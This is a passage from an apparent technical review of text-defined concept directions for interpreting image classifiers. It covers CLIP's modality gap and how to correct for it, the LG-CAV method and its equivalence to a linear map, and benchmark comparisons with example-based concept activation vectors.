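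Asking a language model about the classes tends to produce concepts people already expect. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, instead took the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images. They applied the same 0.9 filter and also dropped two-word phrases whose vectors were close to the average of the vectors for their two words. They kept antonyms as separate concepts because they found that antonyms are not opposites in CLIP's space, so reversing the direction for "day" doesn't give a direction for "night".

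Canizales and colleagues started from about 13,000 words in the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photos. They kept words with a clear dictionary meaning, filtered out near-synonyms, and removed words too similar to the class names. Without this last step, the top concept for a class is often the class itself, as happened with "orangutan" in Nicolson and colleagues' results.

Canizales and colleagues then tested whether the remaining 1,500 words could be cut further. They removed every concept on a list from each image's vector and counted how often the prediction changed. If most predictions stay the same, the list is missing something the model uses. With CLIP as the classifier, removing the 150 concepts most strongly present in the images was enough to change at least 75% of predictions under each of three removal methods. When they chose concepts by how common the words were,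 they needed 650 to reach the same threshold. Removing any 150 directions from a 512-number vector does some damage, but removing the 150 most common words changed fewer than 37.5% of predictions under two of the methods.

For chest X-rays, Nicolson and colleagues drew their sentences at random from the "findings" and "impression" sections of radiologists' reports. These sentences use the right vocabulary and required no extra work from clinicians. But a single sentence often covers several findings. For example, one describes a newly placed catheter, fluid around the lung and a partly collapsed lung, so a high sensitivity to that sentence doesn't show which of the three the model responds to. Other sentences say that something is unchanged since an earlier X-ray, which a single image can't show. Splitting the sentences into separate findings and dropping the comparisons would make the results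 easier to interpret.

### How large the gap is

*Mind the Gap* (2022) first described the modality gap, in which CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the joint space. Bhalla and colleagues checked this on COCO and found that cosine similarities were clearly positive between pairs of images and between pairs of captions, but closer to zero between images and captions.

Zhang and colleagues give two causes for the gap. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, so two encoders start with two separate cones. Training then preserves the separation. If all text vectors shift equally in a direction along which the image vectors don't vary, the similarities of all pairs, true or mismatched, change by the same amount, so CLIP's loss stays the same. *Cross the Gap* (2025) adds that the gap is larger when the loss uses a lower temperature, which exaggerates small differences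 in similarity. Enlarging the joint space didn't reduce the gap in *Mind the Gap*, where models with 64, 128, 256 and 512 dimensions all had a gap of about 0.34 to 0.35.

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap for CLIP on COCO. The vectors have length 1, yet an image and its own caption were on average 1.18 apart, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.3. To test whether the gap is the same everywhere, they compared it with the overall mean gap. The gap between the average image and the average caption of a class had a length of 0.88 and a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the overall mean. For single pairs, the similarity was 0.70.

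The gap is therefore close to a constant vector for whole classes but not for single pairs. Squaring the cosine gives the share of the gap's squared length that lies along the common direction, which is about 88% for COCO classes but only about half for single pairs. For ImageNet classes the cosine similarity was 0.83, so about 30% of the squared length varies from class to class, and subtracting a constant can't correct that part.

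### When a linear function ignores the gap

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier trained on image vectors can work equally well on text vectors, despite the gap. Write the gap as δ = c − t, where c and t belong to a matching image and caption. The proof assumes that

- δ is identical for every pair;
- δ · c is the same for every image, so image vectors don't vary along the gap;
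- apart from this constant component, the image vectors average to zero;
- the classifier W has no constant term and minimises squared error plus a penalty λ‖W‖², with λ > 0, on targets that average to zero.

Each image vector can then be written as c′ + τδ, where c′ averages to zero and is at right angles to δ, and τ is a fixed number. The squared error splits into τ²‖Wδ‖² and a second term that depends only on what W does to c′. The best W has Wδ = 0, because this removes the first term without increasing the second and also keeps the penalty low. Since c = t + δ, this means Wc = Wt, so the classifier gives the image and its caption the same scores.

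The maps from the previous section are also linear regressions, so a similar argument applies to them. If δ · c is constant over the probe images, it has no covariance with the target model's features, and Mδ = 0. Then

Gᵀδ = A⁻¹Mδ = 0

and the map into the joint space ignores the gap without any correction. The map out of the joint space, H = MB⁻¹, is less safe. B has no inverse here, because the CLIP vectors have no variance along δ. Adding a small penalty on the size of H solves this and gives Hδ = 0. Gradient descent without a penalty doesn't, because the images determine only the combined effect of Hδ and the constant d, and the split between them depends on the random starting values. Text vectors have a different component along δ, so the split affects h(t). The result is a partly arbitrary vector added to every concept direction.

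Zhang and colleagues' own tests show that the assumptions hold only roughly. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors to recognise 80 kinds of object in COCO photos. Its F1 score, a measure that combines missed objects and false alarms, was 67.9% on images and 54.3% on captions. Subtracting the average image vector during training and the average text vector during testing raised the score on captions to 61.7%. If the assumptions held exactly, this correction would have made no difference. Some of the remaining loss probably occurs because captions rarely mention every object in a photo.

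### Rankings survive a constant offset, but signs do not

The map's constant d shifts a class's sensitivities to all concepts equally, and so does a constant gap. Let r be the sum of the two offsets, so that the direction for concept i is

vᵢ = Htᵢ + r

With a linear class score, the sensitivity of class k is

wₖ · vᵢ = wₖ · Htᵢ + wₖ · r

For two concepts i and j, the difference is wₖ · H(tᵢ − tⱼ). The offset r cancels, so it does not affect the ranking of concepts within a class.

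But wₖ · r does depend on the class. In this made-up example, the offset adds 0.5 for zebra and subtracts 0.2 for horse:

| Concept | Zebra, no offset | Zebra, with offset | Horse, no offset | Horse, with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | 0.6 | 1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| grass | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| metal | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.7 |

The offset doesn't change either ranking. But it makes "metal" seem to count in favour of zebra, and "grass" seem to matter more for zebra than for horse, when the reverse is true. TCAV scores depend on signs, so at the penultimate layer the offset would change zebra's score for "metal" from 0 to 1.

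The offset is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if the user doesn't scale the directions to the same length. For example, if a class has weights (1, 0) and the two concept directions are (1, 0) and (2, 1), their sensitivities after scaling to length 1 are 1 and 0.89. Adding the offset (0, 2), which has no effect on the class score, changes the directions to (1, 2) and (2, 3). After scaling, their sensitivities are 0.45 and 0.55, so the ranking reverses. Removing the offset before scaling prevents this.

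The user can remove it without refitting the map by subtracting each class's average sensitivity over all concepts on the list. This leaves wₖ · H(tᵢ − mean(t)), which no longer contains r. However, zero now means "average for this list", so every class has both positive and negative concepts, regardless of the model. Adding irrelevant concepts to the list moves the zero point and can change signs again.

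### Ways to correct for the gap

The most common correction is to subtract one mean from the image vectors and another from the text vectors. Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average COCO image vector from each image vector and the average concept vector from each concept vector, then scale the results back to length 1. Canizales and colleagues do the same after averaging over their templates. *Hide and Seek* (2026) subtracts only a text mean, which it estimates from a large, varied set of generic words.

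For a concept direction from a linear map with a constant term, the text mean is the one that matters. Subtracting a mean from the image vectors before fitting changes d but not H. The corrected direction is

v = H(t − mean(t))

which leaves out d altogether. This is the same as subtracting each class's average sensitivity, as long as the mean covers the same list of concepts. Scaling t − mean(t) back to length 1 goes further and can change the ranking. It stretches concepts close to the mean more than others, so a vague word like "thing" can end up with as long a vector as "zebra".

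The mean should come from text in the same format as the concepts. In Canizales and colleagues' formula, the concept vectors are averages over 69 captions, but the mean is over bare words, so whatever "a photo of a" adds to a caption stays in every concept vector.

Subtracting a neutral prompt avoids this mismatch. The direction for "striped" becomes

v = H(t("a photo of a striped object") − t("a photo of an object"))

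Subtraction largely cancels the common wording, along with any constant gap between text and images. With several templates, the user can subtract the neutral version of each one before averaging. Zhang and colleagues make a similar comparison to measure the influence of an attribute. They give a classifier pairs of texts, such as "a photo of" a bird species with and without "on the ocean", and average the change in the predicted probability of "waterbird".

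If all concepts share the same baseline, replacing the list's mean with a neutral prompt shifts every direction by the same vector, so the ranking stays the same but the meaning of a positive sign changes. With the neutral prompt, a positive sign for "striped" means that the class score rises when an unspecified object becomes striped. This is usually what the user wants to know, and it doesn't depend on what else is on the list. But every sign then depends on how CLIP encodes one rather unusual phrase, so a useful check is whether the signs hold with "a photo of something" as the baseline.

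In addition to subtracting, *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) rescales each entry in the text vectors to match its spread in the image vectors. This can change the ranking of concepts, since each entry gets a different factor. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) moves image and text vectors towards each other by an adjustable amount. For a concept direction without rescaling, this amount does not affect the ranking.

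Nicolson and colleagues rely on the cycle loss for text vectors and don't subtract anything. The cycle loss doesn't remove the gap and may preserve it, because the two maps can recover a text vector completely only if they carry its component along the gap into the target model's features and back. That gives all the concept directions a common part that real images hardly use. This doesn't affect their rankings, which use unscaled directions, but it can affect signs and comparisons between classes. A user can keep the cycle loss and still subtract a neutral prompt's vector when computing the direction.

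### Whether removing the gap helps

Researchers have reported both benefits and harm from reducing the gap. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, attribute much of the disagreement to what is done with the vectors afterwards. In each of 23 pairings of a CLIP or SigLIP model with a dataset, they found that a single direction contained 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and the average text. They then compared four corrections on three tasks: zero-shot classification, retrieval between images and captions, and search of a collection containing both.

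| Correction | Classification accuracy (points) | Image–caption retrieval (recall) | Mixed search (ranking quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a fixed offset along the main direction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the main direction | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete it, then rescale to length 1 | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract separate means, then rescale | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

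All four helped in mixed search, where images otherwise match images and texts match texts regardless of content. Classification improved only when separate means were subtracted. The fixed offset changed 27% of the predictions but lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, because corrections cancelled out many of the new errors.

The classification result follows from the same algebra as the sign problem. Sharma and Saxena subtracted the offset from the image, so each class's score changed by an amount that depended on its text vector. With concept directions, the offset is on the text side and is the same for every concept, so it cancels within a class. Sharma and Saxena didn't test concept directions, but their results are a reason to prefer subtracting separate means to deleting a direction, which also removes any meaning along it.

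Subtracting the means leaves other differences between images and texts. After this correction, Sharma and Saxena could still tell the two apart by their overall distributions in 21 of the 23 combinations. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) likewise finds that a correction based on means can bring the averages together but leave the distributions almost as far apart as before.

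Some of the remaining difference between text and images may be useful. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue that images and text express partly different things, and that a model should represent both. They sorted the 1,024 entries of a CLIP model's vectors by whether images or text activated them more. Text-dominated entries often responded to feelings and atmosphere, and image-dominated ones to colours and repeated patterns. Deleting the image-dominated entries reduced accuracy on an image task from 77.6% to 75.0%, while deleting the same number of random entries reduced it to 75.7%. This small difference is weak evidence that the division matters much in practice. If it does, words like "romantic" would make poor concept directions, because a map fitted on images is unlikely to learn what they correspond to.

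In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that images and texts share. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions and approximate each vector as a combination of a few of them. In all four models they tested, including CLIP and SigLIP, most directions were active almost only for images or almost only for texts. This seems to suggest that a text vector can't stand in for an image concept.

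However, many of these directions were nearly perpendicular to the gap, especially in CLIP, and could barely distinguish images from texts. Papadimitriou and colleagues explain this by noting that sparse autoencoders keep only the highest activations for each input, so a small but consistent advantage for images is enough to make a direction appear only in images. They also found pairs of similarly oriented directions, one for images and one for texts, that were active for matching inputs. For example, an image direction for surfboards was linked to a group of related text directions.

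This supports using text to find image concepts, but the matching directions are similar, not identical, and the match may be better for some concepts than others. The most heavily used directions were often good at distinguishing images from texts. The autoencoders found the 512 most-used directions consistently across training runs, but not the others, which included concepts such as "yaks". This inconsistency may reflect the autoencoders more than the model, but the evidence for a match between text and images is still much weaker for rare concepts than for common ones.

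## Training a direction to imitate CLIP's scores

The modality gap causes less trouble if the text vector stays in CLIP's space. Huang and colleagues keep it there in LG-CAV (language-guided CAV), which trains a separate vector in the target model's space to imitate CLIP's scores. The simplest version of this method produces exactly the direction Gᵀt that a linear map into the joint space gives. LG-CAV differs from that version in several ways, one of which makes constant offsets matter again.

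### The training steps

For one concept, such as "a cat animal with orange stripes", the training has three steps:

1. Run the probe images through CLIP and compute each image's score y, the cosine similarity between its CLIP vector c and the text vector t.
2. Run the same images through the target model and compute the cosine similarity between each image's features z and a trainable vector v.
3. Adjust v by gradient descent to minimise

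mean over the probe images of (cos(v, z) − y)²

Both models stay fixed, so training changes only the entries of v. Huang and colleagues use cosines because the lengths of feature vectors differ a lot between models. They also argue that scores carry more information than the yes-or-no labels of the example-based recipe, since an image with faint stripes can get an intermediate score.

This loss did not work well alone, so they made three additions. The most important is Gaussian alignment, which rescales CLIP's scores to a range that suits the target model. To estimate that range, Huang and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the target model's features for every pair of probe images. They then shift and stretch the CLIP scores to have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as these similarities:

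y′ = σ_target · (y − μ_CLIP) / σ_CLIP + μ_target

Suppose CLIP's scores for "striped" average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and pairs of images in the target model have an average similarity of 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.08. An image with a CLIP score of 0.24 is two standard deviations above average, so its new training target is 0.64 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.80.

Another addition is to average the text vector over 29 caption templates, much as Moayeri and colleagues do. The last one gives more weight to probe images that represent the concept "stably". For each probe image, Huang and colleagues compute its similarity, in the target model, to a set of images known to show the concept. If s is the standard deviation of these similarities and N the number of probe images, the image's weight in the loss is

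N · exp(−s) / (sum of exp(−s) over all probe images)

The full LG-CAV method requires labelled positive images, so it is not text-only. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) give this requirement as one of two differences between LG-CAV and their own method.

### What each addition contributes

Huang and colleagues tested the additions on Broden, a collection of images labelled with visual concepts, using nine target models trained on ImageNet. They used two measures. Concept accuracy is the percentage of test images that v sorts correctly into those with and without the concept, where guessing would give 50%. The other measure is the average cosine similarity between v and the gradient of a class score, for concepts and classes that a language model considers closely related. These are the averages over the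 nine models:

| Version of LG-CAV | Concept accuracy (%) | Cosine with related classes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation loss alone | 66.7 | 0.06 |
| + Gaussian alignment | 72.5 | 0.16 |
| + averaged prompts | 73.6 | 0.20 |
| + weighted probe images | 74.6 | 0.25 |

All of these versions, including the one in the top row, used labelled images as well as text. For every concept, Huang and colleagues also trained v on ten labelled images with the concept and ten without, by adding an ordinary classifier's loss to the imitation loss. Without alignment, adding the text lowered concept accuracy below what the same 20 images gave alone. Quality rose as they gave the imitation loss more weight, up to a factor of 3, and then fell, which suggests that the labelled images contributed something the text did not.

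The gain from weighting the probe images is hard to explain. ResNet features are never negative, so their cosine similarities lie between 0 and 1, and one image can get at most about 1.7 times the weight of another. If the standard deviations range from 0.05 to 0.10, the weights differ by only about 5%. Such mild reweighting should barely change v, yet the average cosine with related classes rose by a quarter. The formula also gives more weight to images that are equally unlike all the positive examples, and it isn't obvious that these images are useful. Someone should replicate the gain before users collect labelled images for the weighting.

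In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues wrote descriptions for 40 ImageNet classes, such as "a round marine animal with a stocky tail", and trained a vector for each without labelled images. For each description, they took the 50 test images that CLIP matched best and checked how many were among the 100 images that the vector scored highest. On average, 73% to 86% were, depending on the target model, compared with about 5% for random vectors. The imitation therefore works without labels, but CLIP also chose the images counted as correct, so a vector that copied CLIP's mistakes would have scored just as well.

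### The same direction as the linear map

Huang and colleagues present LG-CAV as an alternative to a linear map. The following derivation, which is not theirs, shows how close the two are. Assume that

- both models' vectors are centred, so that they average to zero over the probe images;
- the loss uses plain dot products instead of cosines;
- the map G and the vector v are fitted to the same images with squared error.

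The loss for v is then the mean of (v · z − t · c)². As before, A is the covariance matrix of the features and M holds the covariances between features and CLIP entries. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives Av = Mt, so

v = A⁻¹Mt = Gᵀt

This is because least squares fits each CLIP entry separately. The score t · c is a weighted sum of those entries, so its best linear predictor is the same weighted sum of the entries' best linear predictors. In the earlier example with two features, the score is proportional to 0.5z₁ + z₂, so the vector that imitates it is proportional to (0.5, 1), the same direction that mapping in gives.

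This casts doubt on one of Huang and colleagues' explanations. They argue that LG-CAV produces better directions than a linear map because it optimises each concept's vector individually. But under these assumptions, individual optimisation adds nothing, since G already contains the best vector for every sentence. Any advantage has to come from the other differences, such as the cosines, the choice of probe images or the 20 labelled images per concept. (They also describe the linear map they compared with as running from CLIP's space to the target model's, which would give Ht and not Gᵀt.)

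It also follows that an imitating vector consists of detector weights, so its class sensitivities need the same sign check as those from Gᵀt.

Other methods stay closer to the plain regression. *CEIR* (2023), which predates LG-CAV, trains a linear layer with one output per concept to mirror CLIP's scores for a whole list of concepts. Janizek and colleagues fit each vector by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the length of v:

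v = (A + λI)⁻¹Mt

Here I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution still equals Gᵀt if G is fitted with the same penalty. Their target models take in images and text and answer in text, and z is the vector inside the model at the last word of the prompt. Because z has thousands of entries and they use only a few hundred probe images, infinitely many vectors would fit the scores perfectly without a penalty. Their formula, as printed, has no constant term, so a user who adopts it should centre the features and scores first. Otherwise, v will also have to account for the average score.

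Computing a separate vector for every concept with a formula takes very little time, because the inverse is the same for all of them. On 328 skin photos, a full run took Janizek and colleagues 60 to 90 seconds, and going from 500 concepts to 20,000 added only 8 seconds.

They also checked the sensitivities on drawings of simple shapes, using models they had fine-tuned to rely on known features to different degrees. For six of eight pairs of features, such as red and green, the sensitivities correlated above 0.6 with the feature's real effect. The sensitivities failed for the other two pairs, left versus right and top versus bottom. This may be because CLIP's scores contain little information about position, in which case no regression on those scores can recover it. In another test on the six successful pairs, one feature counted against the class but appeared mostly with it in the probe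 images. The sensitivity had the correct negative sign in 92% of cases. This is encouraging for detector weights, although the test favors them because they cancel out whatever tends to appear with the concept.

### Why rescaling matters with cosines

Gaussian alignment would not change the direction found by an ordinary regression. If v · z + b is the best fit to the scores y, then the best fit to αy + β, where α is positive, is αv · z + (αb + β). Multiplying by α changes the vector's length but not its direction, and adding β changes only the constant, as a constant modality gap does.

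LG-CAV's loss has no constant term, and the length of v cancels out of the cosine. The direction of v therefore has to account for the average and spread of the scores as well as their ranking. This explanation is again derived from the loss. Huang and colleagues say only that the two models' similarities have very different distributions.

Let u and ẑ be v and z scaled to length 1, m the mean of ẑ over the probe images, and ȳ the mean score. The loss then splits into two parts:

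(u · m − ȳ)² + mean of (u · (ẑ − m) − (y − ȳ))²

The part before the plus sign depends only on the average score and contains no information about the concept, yet it is zero only when u is at a particular angle to m. In the example above, the average similarity between pairs of images is 0.64, which is almost exactly m · m, so m has length 0.8. CLIP's original scores average 0.20, so this part is zero when the cosine between u and m is 0.20 / 0.8 = 0.25, an angle of about 76°. After alignment the average is 0.64, so the cosine must be 0.8, an angle of about 37°. Both sets of scores rank the images identically, but they lead to different directions.

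The spread of CLIP's scores also matters. If they vary much less than similarities in the target model, u can match them only if most of its length lies in directions along which the images hardly vary. Those directions may be unrelated to the concept. This may be why the cosine with related classes was so low before alignment and nearly tripled after it.

However, alignment also places u at the same angle to m as a typical image, whatever the concept. In the example, 64% of u's squared length lies along m, so even two unrelated concepts would have vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.64. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) makes the same point about vectors inside other models, where a shared component dominates the cosine similarities without centring. Examples from Huang and colleagues fit this explanation. In a ResNet-18, the vector for orange stripes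 had cosines of 0.72 to 0.76 with four high-scoring images, but still 0.43 and 0.44 with two low-scoring ones.

The shared component acts like the constant offset from the modality gap, so it can change the signs of scores but hardly affects their rankings. A user can again subtract the average over a list of concepts. Alternatively, centring the features and running an ordinary regression with a constant avoids the problem and makes alignment unnecessary. Huang and colleagues did not report a comparison with this simpler method.

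### Probe images, CLIP model and layer

For each concept, Huang and colleagues used 1,000 probe images, half with the highest CLIP scores and half with the lowest. On both measures, these gave better vectors than random images did. Using more images improved the vectors only up to a certain number. CLIP has to encode the whole pool to find these images, but only once for all concepts.

In a random sample, few images show a rare concept, so most of the differences in score are noise. Selecting the images with the highest and lowest scores increases the real differences. If the features and scores followed a joint normal distribution, this selection would change only the length of v in an ordinary regression. Real images don't follow that distribution, so the selection can also change v's direction. For example, if the lowest-scoring images for "striped" are mostly documents, v may partly separate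 photos from documents. Looking at the images at both ends of the selection can reveal this.

The choice of CLIP model made little difference. For a ResNet-18, concept accuracy was 76.1% with a convolutional CLIP, 77.5% with ViT-L/14, 77.9% with ViT-B/16 and 78.2% with ViT-B/32. Huang and colleagues attribute the convolutional model's result to its lower zero-shot accuracy. That doesn't explain why the largest of the three transformers did worst among them. Huang and colleagues suggest that the smaller transformers, which divide images into larger patches, focus more on overall content than on detail. Newer image-text models helped somewhat more. Replacing CLIP with EVA-CLIP of the same size raised concept accuracy by 1.2 to 3.1 points across four target models.

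Layer depth had a larger effect. When Huang and colleagues used features from an intermediate layer, concept accuracy fell from 77.5% to 71.0% for a ResNet-18 and from 70.5% to 60.8% for a vision transformer. The cosine with related classes fell from about 0.25 to less than 0.02 in all three models they tested. The drop in cosine probably overstates the loss of quality, because intermediate layers have many more features and cosines tend to shrink with more dimensions.

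### Reweighting training images to correct a model

Huang and colleagues also used the vectors to improve the target models. They paired each class with a related concept and trained its vector from text alone, without the labelled images or the weights that depend on them. They then retrained the model's final layer, giving more weight to the training images of a class that were closer to its concept vector. With n images in the class, an image's weight is

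n · exp(cos(v, z)) / (sum of exp(cos(v, z)) over the class)

With cosines between 0.43 and 0.76, the most typical image would count about 1.4 times as much as the least typical one. This weighting is meant to help the model learn "tiger cat" mainly from cats with visible orange stripes, and less from other things in the photos.

Writing a description for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take too long, so the prompts had the form "a photo of class k, not k′", where k′ is the class the model most often confuses with k. Accuracy rose for all nine models, but by only 0.39 percentage points on average and at most 0.68 (from 75.60% to 76.28% for a DenseNet-169). When the final layer was instead retrained to match CLIP's predictions, the average gain was 0.17 points.

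The gains are small but consistent, with standard deviations of 0.04 points or less for the four models where Huang and colleagues report them. It is less clear that the concepts caused the gains, because the paper compares the retrained models with the originals, whose final layers had no extra training, and reports no run that retrained the layer with equal weights. Overall accuracy also can't show whether a model has stopped relying on the wrong cues. The paper's only evidence of that is individual examples, such as a tiger cat that the model labelled "tabby cat" before retraining and classified correctly afterward.

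## How text-defined directions compare with example-based ones in accuracy and cost

A text-defined direction can match an example-based one by picking out the same images, pointing the same way, or giving the same class sensitivities. A match in one of these doesn't guarantee a match in the others. In the earlier example with two features, two directions for the same text had a cosine similarity of 0.8, but one counted in favour of a class and the other against it.

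Most published tests measure how well directions pick out images. Moayeri and colleagues tested only this, while Huang and colleagues also measured how closely their directions match related classes. Nicolson and colleagues computed class sensitivities from text but did not compare them with results from example images. No study up to late 2026 seems to report the cosine similarity between text-defined and example-based directions for the same concepts, or compare how the two rank concepts for a class. Astolfi and colleagues came closest by comparing directions from real photos with directions from images that a generator made from text.

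### Picking out the right images

Moayeri and colleagues mapped each target model's features into CLIP's space and used text vectors as a zero-shot classifier. The target models had about 25 million parameters and were trained only on ImageNet. The CLIP model had about 80 million parameters.

Self-supervised vision transformers reached 85% accuracy in a task with 17 broad groups of animals, such as salamanders, turtles and lizards. They were trained without class labels, so they must have learned to separate the groups from the images alone. The task was fairly easy for the map, though, because the map was fitted on images from the same dataset, ImageNet. On some other tasks, a few target models beat the CLIP model that supplied the text vectors.

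Accuracy was much lower on digits, with most models doing little better than chance on handwritten digits and house numbers. A ResNet trained to resist adversarial changes to its input did about twice as well as the others on handwritten digits, but still far worse than CLIP, whose accuracy was also low. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models have not learned what distinguishes digits, since this is of little use on ImageNet. Training a classifier on the same features with labelled digits would test this explanation. If it succeeded, the features would contain the information, and the errors would come from the text or the map.

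Most target models recognised plain patches of colour better than CLIP did. This test had only 11 images, one per colour, so each answer counted for 9 percentage points of accuracy.

Moayeri and colleagues tested single attributes on RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photos in ten classes with labels for 28 attributes. They scored each photo against the text vector for each attribute, using a ResNet-50 as the target model. They measured AUROC, the probability that a photo with the attribute scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The average was 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. AUROC was highest for parts of objects, at close to 1, and lowest for colours.

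The two colour results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A patch has only one colour, while a photo has many, and the background colour can outweigh the object's. In one of Moayeri and colleagues' examples, a classifier built on the attribute scores mistook a truck for a ship, mainly because of the score for "blue", and the photo contained a lot of blue sky. The patch test also only requires the correct colour to score highest within each image. If some photos score high for every colour, the top colour in each photo stays the same, but the ranking of photos for each colour changes, and so does the AUROC.

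The classifier built on the 28 attribute scores classified 93.8% of RIVAL10 images correctly, compared with 94.5% for a classifier that used the true attribute labels. This is not strong evidence that the directions measure the attributes they are named after, because any 28 reasonably varied projections of a ResNet-50's features might separate ten classes well.

None of these tests includes a direction trained on labelled images of the concept, so their scores are hard to judge. An AUROC of 0.8 would be poor if training on 50 example images gave 0.95, but very good if it gave 0.82. Even with labels, many concepts are hard to detect from a model's features. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trained linear classifiers on a ResNet-18's features to detect the labelled concepts in Broden. It measured average precision, which is high when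 images with the concept rank first, and adjusted it so that guessing would give about 0.3%. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes that such concepts are meant to explain. Poor detection by a text-defined direction is therefore not always caused by the text.

### The Broden benchmark

Huang and colleagues compared text-based and example-based methods on 468 Broden concepts and nine target models. They kept only images with a single labelled concept, about 38 per concept. For each concept, they used ten of these images and ten random images of other concepts for training, and the rest for testing. These are the results for three of the target models:

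| Method | Accuracy, ResNet-18 (%) | Accuracy, DenseNet-121 (%) | Accuracy, ViT-B (%) | Cosine with related classes, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary example-based direction | 68.9 | 72.5 | 65.4 | 0.06 |
| Linear map (Text-to-Concept) | 70.0 | 73.7 | 67.2 | 0.09 |
| Adversarially trained example-based direction | 72.6 | 73.9 | 67.8 | 0.10 |
| LG-CAV, imitation loss without additions | 67.2 | 69.4 | 63.2 | 0.05 |
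| LG-CAV, full method | 77.5 | 79.1 | 70.5 | 0.25 |

This comparison uses the same two measures as the previous section, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Huang and colleagues call the cosine with related classes "concept-to-class accuracy".

The full LG-CAV method beats the ordinary directions by 5 to 9 points here, but it trained on the same 20 labelled images as well as on CLIP's scores, so this result doesn't compare text with images. The linear map, the closest of the five to text alone, beat the ordinary directions by 1 to 2 points. On the ResNet-18, the gap was 1.1 points, with standard deviations across four runs of 0.7 points for the map and 0.4 for the ordinary directions. So for these concepts, a description worked about as well as ten example images, or slightly better.

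Ten images is a small number, even compared with the 30 that Kim and colleagues used for "arms". Example-based directions improve with more images, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether text-defined directions would still do better with 50 or 100.

The ordinary directions may also have been trained too little. Each got ten passes through 20 images at a low learning rate, or 200 image presentations in total. LG-CAV got ten passes through another 1,000 probe images. A vector that has moved only slightly from its random starting point will be a bad detector, whatever the images show. The simplest remedy would be to subtract the mean features of the negative images from those of the positive images, which requires no iterative training, but the benchmark doesn't include this method.

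Comparing LG-CAV with the adversarially trained directions gives a fairer idea of what text adds. These directions come from an older method that uses no text and makes small, deliberately unhelpful changes to the example images' features during training. On the ResNet-18, they scored 3.7 points higher than the ordinary directions from images alone, and the full LG-CAV scored another 4.8 points higher. On the other two models in the table, the full LG-CAV led the adversarially trained directions by 5.2 and 2.7 points.

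Concept accuracy also requires a threshold that separates "present" from "absent". A text vector ranks images but doesn't come with a threshold, so someone who wants yes-or-no answers still needs a few labelled images to set one. AUROC would have avoided the need for a threshold.

The cosine with related classes is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues count a concept and a class as related if a language model gives their names a similarity above 0.6, but this doesn't show whether the target model uses the concept to recognise the class. If a model recognises zebras by their outline and ignores the stripes, the correct direction for "striped" would have a cosine near zero with the zebra class and score poorly. A method that returned the weights of the class with the most similar name would get a perfect score while revealing nothing about the model. Methods that learn from text have an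 advantage on this measure because CLIP probably associates many of the same words as the language model.

Huang and colleagues also report TCAV scores for the related pairs. For the ResNet-18, the score was 76% with ordinary directions and 96% with the full LG-CAV. At the penultimate layer, the score is the share of pairs with a positive class sensitivity. Most of the published percentages are multiples of 1/130, which suggests that there were only about 130 pairs. The score includes no unrelated pairs, so it can't show whether a method gives those positive sensitivities too.

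### How well example-based directions agree with each other

Two sets of example images can give very different directions for the same concept. This is a useful baseline for judging how well text-defined directions agree with example-based ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed directions for 32 concepts in a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal, both part of Broden. The directions detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two directions for a concept was only about 0.08. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

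With 512 features, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the 32 pairs agree only slightly more than chance would predict. A cosine of 0.1 between a text-defined direction and one of these directions would not show that the text method had failed, because a direction computed from a second set of labelled photos would have done no better.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections' different make-up is the cause. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Using classifier weights as the direction probably also contributes. As in the example of stripes and lighting, a classifier adjusts its weights to cancel other variation among its training images, and this variation differs between collections. Directions from differences of means might agree better, which would be easy to test with the same images.

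The choice of images also changes the explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the scene model's "hockey arena" class with a weighted list of labelled concepts. With ADE20k images, the concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard"; with Pascal images, they were "plaything" and "road". They recommend using images that resemble the target model's training data, which is also the advice for the probe images of a linear map.

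Random images also cause variation, but this is easy to reduce. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove that the variance of an example-based direction falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. They confirmed this on images, tables and text, with N between 10 and 300. The TCAV score often stays unstable even with more random images, as Schnoor and colleagues also found, but averaging it over s separate runs reduces its variance in proportion to 1/s.

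Their analysis changes only the random images and keeps the concept images fixed. In practice, concept images are scarcer, at about 50 per concept in Broden, and replacing them can change the direction far more than replacing the random images, as the ADE20k and Pascal results show.

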